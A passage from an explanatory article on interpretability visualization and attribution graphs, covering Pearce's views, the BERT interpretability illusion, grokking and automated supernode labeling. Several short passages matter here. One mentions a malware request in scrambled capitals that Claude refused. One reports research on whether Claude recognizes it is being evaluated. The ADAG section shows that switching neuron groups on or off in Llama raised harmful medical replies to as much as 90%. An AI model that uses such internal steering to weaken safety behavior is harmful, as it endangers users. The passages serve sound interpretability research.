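When they did this to the "Group" features in the acronym example, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1%, and the top prediction became "ADA", at 85%. In the addition example, suppressing the features for numbers ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The size path was mostly unaffected, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9. But suppressing the features for 9 gave 91 instead of the 92 that 6 + 6 would suggest, and the authors caution against reading too much into the exact numbers.

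These tests are less demanding than they look because, with attention frozen, changing a feature is almost certain to affect the features it points to directly. Only the effects further along test the graph. The researchers also tried several ranges of layers for each change and typically used the one with the largest effect.

A broader test on 20 prompts is more convincing. The researchers switched off each feature in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence the graphs assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also made the same changes in the original model and in the corrected copy. The effects were similar one layer later but became less similar over further layers, so the graphs are more reliable for short chains of influence than for long ones.

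### What the graphs leave out

Because attention is frozen, a graph can show that information came from an earlier token but not why the model attended to that token. Suppose a text mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph for the next word, "Sally", traces it to the earlier "Sally" but does not show that the earlier "Aunt" directed the model's attention there. For a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph likewise traces the answer "B" to option B without showing how the model identified 1945 as correct. Pearce co-wrote a later paper on this subject, *Tracing attention computation through feature interactions*, with Kamath, Ameisen and others.

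Error nodes can hide an important part of a computation. Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals, but the researchers could not trace the refusal to its source because almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were errors. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, although a feature's inactivity can matter. Haiku has features that represent being unable to answer, and familiar names such as Michael Jordan suppress them. The researchers found this by comparing prompts about Jordan with prompts about an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

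Each graph covers a single prompt, and its features may not be active on similar ones. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature active on all twelve. They can also calculate connections that do not depend on the prompt, but many of these have no effect because they link features that are never active together. The connections were easier to interpret when the researchers considered only the 2,931 features prominent in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model, and they published a separate interactive display for exploring them.

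### Open release, and neurons as an alternative

Ameisen and colleagues published the code for a simplified version of their interface. The internal version had panels that researchers could rearrange to compare dozens or thousands of features. On May 29, 2025, Anthropic (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software for making attribution graphs of openly available models. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship program led the project with Decode Research. The software uses the same interface as the original papers and lets users change features to test a graph.

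People can also make graphs without installing anything by entering a prompt on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of language models. The site added tools for changing features that August, as Lin (2025) announced in *Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity*. Several research groups have since reproduced the method, and others have extended it to different kinds of models. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends it to models that take both images and text, though human experts still work out the final diagram from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) adapts the graphs to image generators, which turn noise into a picture over many steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one place and step, not the whole image.

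All these tools could display neurons instead of features. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues found random neurons harder to interpret than random features. Of the features they checked, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the preceding layers, so the features were not simply copies of neurons. Ameisen and colleagues found that a neuron's strongest activations often make sense but its weaker ones do not, and that discarding the weaker ones damages the model's output more than using a transcoder does.

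They still expect graphs made of neurons to be useful. Such a graph would need no second network and have no reconstruction errors, but it would have many more active nodes to prune. Readers would also have to read its displays more cautiously, because a neuron's top examples would leave out the unrelated texts that activate it weakly.

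## What Pearce thinks visualization can and cannot do

Pearce does not appear to have published a general statement about visualization in interpretability research. His views appear in passing in his 2018 chart diary, a 2020 announcement, a forum post and several co-authored papers. Only the diary and the announcement list him as the sole author.

### Animation and interaction

Pearce comes closest to stating a design principle in the diary entry on his stock-trading piece, where "models" means the calculations behind a news story, not neural networks. The Wall Street Journal had already published a trading simulator that nearly answered his question, whether to buy or sell after a dip. But readers had to edit a text field and wait for an animation to see the effect of a different trading threshold. Pearce writes that animations are good for introducing a concept but become frustrating when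 they block interaction. He dropped the animation and showed the whole range of thresholds as heatmaps, so readers could compare rules without running them one by one.

He adds that newsrooms waste the medium if readers can examine a model only by downloading a programming notebook. But he concedes that people click on buttons less than designers like to imagine, and that phones limit what a graphic can do.

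In other entries, he responds by reducing how much readers must interact or wait. In a chart about LeBron James, players' names first appeared only on mouseover. Reading the chart took so much mousing that he shrank the circles and printed every name. When a reader complained about the slow animation in the piece on race and family income, he made a static version, which he found denser but less affecting. The trading heatmaps also let readers see how the rules compare without touching the date slider.

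Psychologists had reached a similar view of animation. Tversky, Morrison and Bétrancourt (2002), in *Animation: can it facilitate?*, reviewed experiments comparing animated diagrams with still ones. When animation seemed to teach better, it had usually also given learners more information or let them interact. Tversky and her colleagues concluded that many animations are too fast or too complex to take in, and that interactive control might help.

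This supports Pearce's view of animation more than his view of interactive articles, whose readers can skip the controls. When he announced the PAIR Explorables in 2020, Pearce gave no evidence that moving a slider makes readers better at questioning AI systems.

### Patterns that mislead

Readers who look closely can still draw the wrong conclusion. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues describe how they did so in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), on which Pearce is one of three joint first authors. To find out what individual neurons in BERT's last layer respond to, they listed the sentences that activated each neuron most.

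The text that neuron 221 responded to most suggests a clear but different meaning for the neuron in each of three datasets. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia sentences, they described events introduced by a date, such as an air battle in September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats.

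To check that they were not imagining patterns, the researchers read sets of ten sentences without knowing which were top examples and which were random. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the sets of top examples for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. But they also found one in 82% of the sets of top examples for random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. There is no particular reason to expect a random direction to represent a concept, so finding a pattern in a neuron's top examples is weak evidence that the neuron represents one.

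This happens because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the sentences that lie furthest in any direction tend to resemble one another. Each collection of text occupies its own region of activation space, so changing the collection changes which cluster lies furthest out. Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. Anthropic's later papers use random samples and intervention tests to guard against the same mistake.

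### Explaining large models through small ones

Readers can look at all of a very small network's internals instead of a list of examples. In the 2023 grokking article, Pearce and colleagues write that this can give a good understanding of the network. They compare their networks to the fruit flies that neuroscientists study, whose brains are small enough to map connection by connection.

For larger models, Pearce and his coauthors propose training a simpler model with more of the solution built in, using it to explain a puzzling part of the larger model, and repeating as needed. They take this approach in the article, using a network with 20 trained weights to explain one with 3,216.

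That step worked because both networks add in the same way, which isn't guaranteed. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied learned modular addition by the Clock method, so the five-neuron star would not have explained how it adds. The 2023 article also mentions one-layer networks that learn less circular representations of the same task.

Researchers also need a way to recognize the small model's method inside the large one. Pearce and his coauthors knew to look for the star with a Fourier transform because the weights rose and fell in waves and Nanda had used the transform before. Their larger network also did nothing except add. In a language model, the same components help with other tasks too, so the relevant part is harder to isolate.

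The hardest requirement may be knowing what to build into the simpler model. Pearce and his co-authors placed the numbers on a circle themselves, a natural guess for sums that wrap around. The right structure is much less obvious for a small model meant to explain how a chatbot summarizes a contract.

Kantamneni and Tegmark found circles in language models doing ordinary addition, which suggests that studying small networks had helped show what to look for in larger ones. But researchers had to study the larger models directly to find the rest of the method, such as the straight line for size.

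### Doubts about crisp explanations

*An interactive introduction to grokking and mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce and Ghandeharioun, 2023), a forum post that accompanied the article, contains a more doubtful view. Both signed the post, but it is written in the first person singular, so the view is probably Pearce's. He thinks it is worth continuing to try to scale mechanistic interpretability to more complex models, but he is "less sure extracting crisp explanations will be possible", even if researchers solve superposition.

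His reason is the addition network, which has no superposition once it generalizes and performs a very simple task. Many people had worked on the problem for 18 months, and he was surprised that the solution had taken so long to find. Even after separating a model's concepts, researchers would therefore still have to work out what the separated parts compute together. The post lists open questions even about this small network, such as why the groups with more than five neurons are lopsided.

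The post also refers readers to *The Hydra Effect*, a paper on self-repair in language models. Self-repair means that when researchers disable one component, others partly make up for the loss. This makes a component's role harder to determine, because disabling it may change little even if the model normally relies on it.

Anthropic's later results remove some of this doubt. The diagram of how Claude 3.5 Haiku computes 36 + 59 is a short, checkable explanation of something a large model does, and intervention tests largely support it.

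But the parts of a neat diagram can be messy. Ameisen and colleagues prompted their 18-layer research model for the sport Michael Jordan plays, and it gave "basketball" a probability of 65%. Their diagram has two main paths. One starts from the words "plays" and "sport" and promotes sports in general, while the other starts from Jordan's name and promotes basketball. Suppressing the start of either path greatly reduced the probability of "basketball" and had a smaller effect on the other path, as expected from the diagram.

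The box labeled with Jordan's name, however, includes features for the name Michael, for other celebrities, and for Jordan together with unrelated concepts. One of its features responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Michael Jordan. Ameisen and colleagues grouped these features because they play a similar role on this prompt. The explanation is clear at the level of boxes, but it does not show how the model combines these mixed features into its information about Jordan.

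The Claude results show that Pearce's doubt was too strong for some well-chosen behaviors. His reason for doubting still holds, because the researchers had to do much of the interpretation after separating the features.

Some researchers have since stopped aiming for complete explanations. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) says his team at Google DeepMind moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to work that it can test on current models and connect to specific safety goals. He cites Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet recognizes that it is being evaluated, in which steering the activations worked better than more complex methods. His argument is about which research is most productive, and researchers who keep looking for crisp explanations may still find them.

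### Whether people must do the looking

Interpreting a single attribution graph can take a researcher one to two hours. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping of features into supernodes, for instance by clustering features with similar connections, but no automatic method covered all the kinds of groups they needed. The right grouping depends on the question, and a researcher studying capitalization would separate the "Digital" features that the acronym diagram puts in one box. The team sometimes started from automatic labels for individual features, but generally found human labels more reliable.

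Three groups have since automated more of this work. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a few related prompts. For example, one feature is active on "is" in "The capital of the state containing Dallas is". In other prompts it is active on "the" or "as", always just before the word "capital", so its role is to promote that word.

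They tested the groups on Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, by trying to make it answer "Austin" when asked about cities in the 49 other states. They suppressed the features for the original state and amplified those for Dallas, Texas, and Austin. This succeeded for 40 states with automatic groups and for 38 with human-made ones. Random features never worked, and features chosen only for their influence worked for six states. Only the Dallas graph had human-made groups, so both versions used automatic groups for the original state.

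The method did less well elsewhere. Swaps succeeded for 72.8% of all pairs of states and 77.8% of pairs in a task about authors, but for only 41.7% in a task about company founders and 18.9% in one about painters' first names. The scoring was also lenient, because a swap counted as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked at any strength tested. But random features were scored the same way and succeeded at most 7.6% of the time.

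Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, group neurons instead of transcoder features. For each neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, they calculate which words in the prompt activate it and which possible next words it promotes or suppresses. If two neurons have an input similarity of a and an output similarity of b, their overall similarity is

2ab / (a + b).

With a = 0.9 and b = 0.1, this gives 0.18, whereas a simple average would give 0.5. Negative similarities count as zero. Neurons that respond to the same words but push the answer in opposite directions therefore rarely end up in the same supernode. The researchers still choose the number of supernodes by hand.

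A language model then describes each supernode. A second model uses the description to predict which words activate the supernode or how it affects the answer, and the description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the true values. On eight human-made supernodes, the automatic descriptions scored 0.774 for inputs, about the same as an expert's 0.779. For effects on the answer, they scored 0.812 and the expert's scored 0.648. The comparison involved only one expert, and the language model's score was the best of 20 attempts.

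Arora and colleagues also applied the method to a prompt that sometimes gets Llama to give dangerous medical advice. The user complains about earlier "ridiculous" advice, has five pills left and is in a hurry. Without any changes, 28% of the replies were harmful. The table shows the results of switching off or doubling four of the supernodes, with 50 replies in each case.

| Automatic label | Harmful replies when switched off | Harmful replies when doubled |
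|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| ridiculous-to-introductory | 12% | 90% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The method found groups of neurons that strongly affect the model's behavior, but their labels are a poor guide to the direction of the effect. Switching off the group labeled "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful replies, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" doubled them, the opposite of what one would expect from the labels.

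*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses the simplest design. GPT-5 mini describes each feature from five example texts and the words the feature promotes or suppresses. It then uses these descriptions to sort the 50 most influential features into supernodes, adds the other features in batches, and cleans up the result. This costs about five cents for a small graph and 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.

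They tried the program on 100 questions that require an intermediate step, such as getting from Dallas to Texas. It produced a supernode for the right state or country in 97 cases. In two others it missed features that were present, and in the last, the graph contained no such features. Suppressing these supernodes made the correct answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely.

Patel and colleagues also compared their automatic supernodes with human-made ones for 15 graphs. A language model read a supernode's description and chose which one of ten feature descriptions belonged to it. The model was right 67% of the time for human-made supernodes and 81 to 83% of the time for automatic ones of comparable size. When asked to pick out matching texts instead, it scored about 82% for both kinds.

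Results on addition weaken those scores as a reply to Ameisen and colleagues. On about 200 addition problems, only 12 of 1,885 automatic supernodes had names that described a step in the arithmetic. Most names referred to digits or symbols in the prompt, and many others to producing a number. Yet these supernodes scored 87% on the first test and 70% on the second, compared with 10% and 50% for guessing. The tests measure whether a supernode's members belong together, and members can belong together without explaining anything.

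Ameisen and colleagues also misread an addition feature until they saw its operand plot. GPT-5 mini had no such plot. Nor did it have the features' positions in the model or their connections, which Patel and colleagues suggest adding. It may therefore have failed on addition because it lacked information, and better displays could help language models as well as people.

For now, automation may be most useful for deciding which graphs a person should review. Patel and colleagues annotated 1,000 graphs for sentences from Wikipedia and had another model, GPT-5.4, rate how interesting they were. They reviewed ten themselves and found two worth reporting. In one, the text described a highway that "begins to follow the North", and Gemma continued with "Fork". Features for rivers were active although the text had not mentioned water, and when the researchers let the model continue, it wrote about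 the Flathead River. They suspect that it had planned the river before naming it, but they cannot confirm this from the graph alone.
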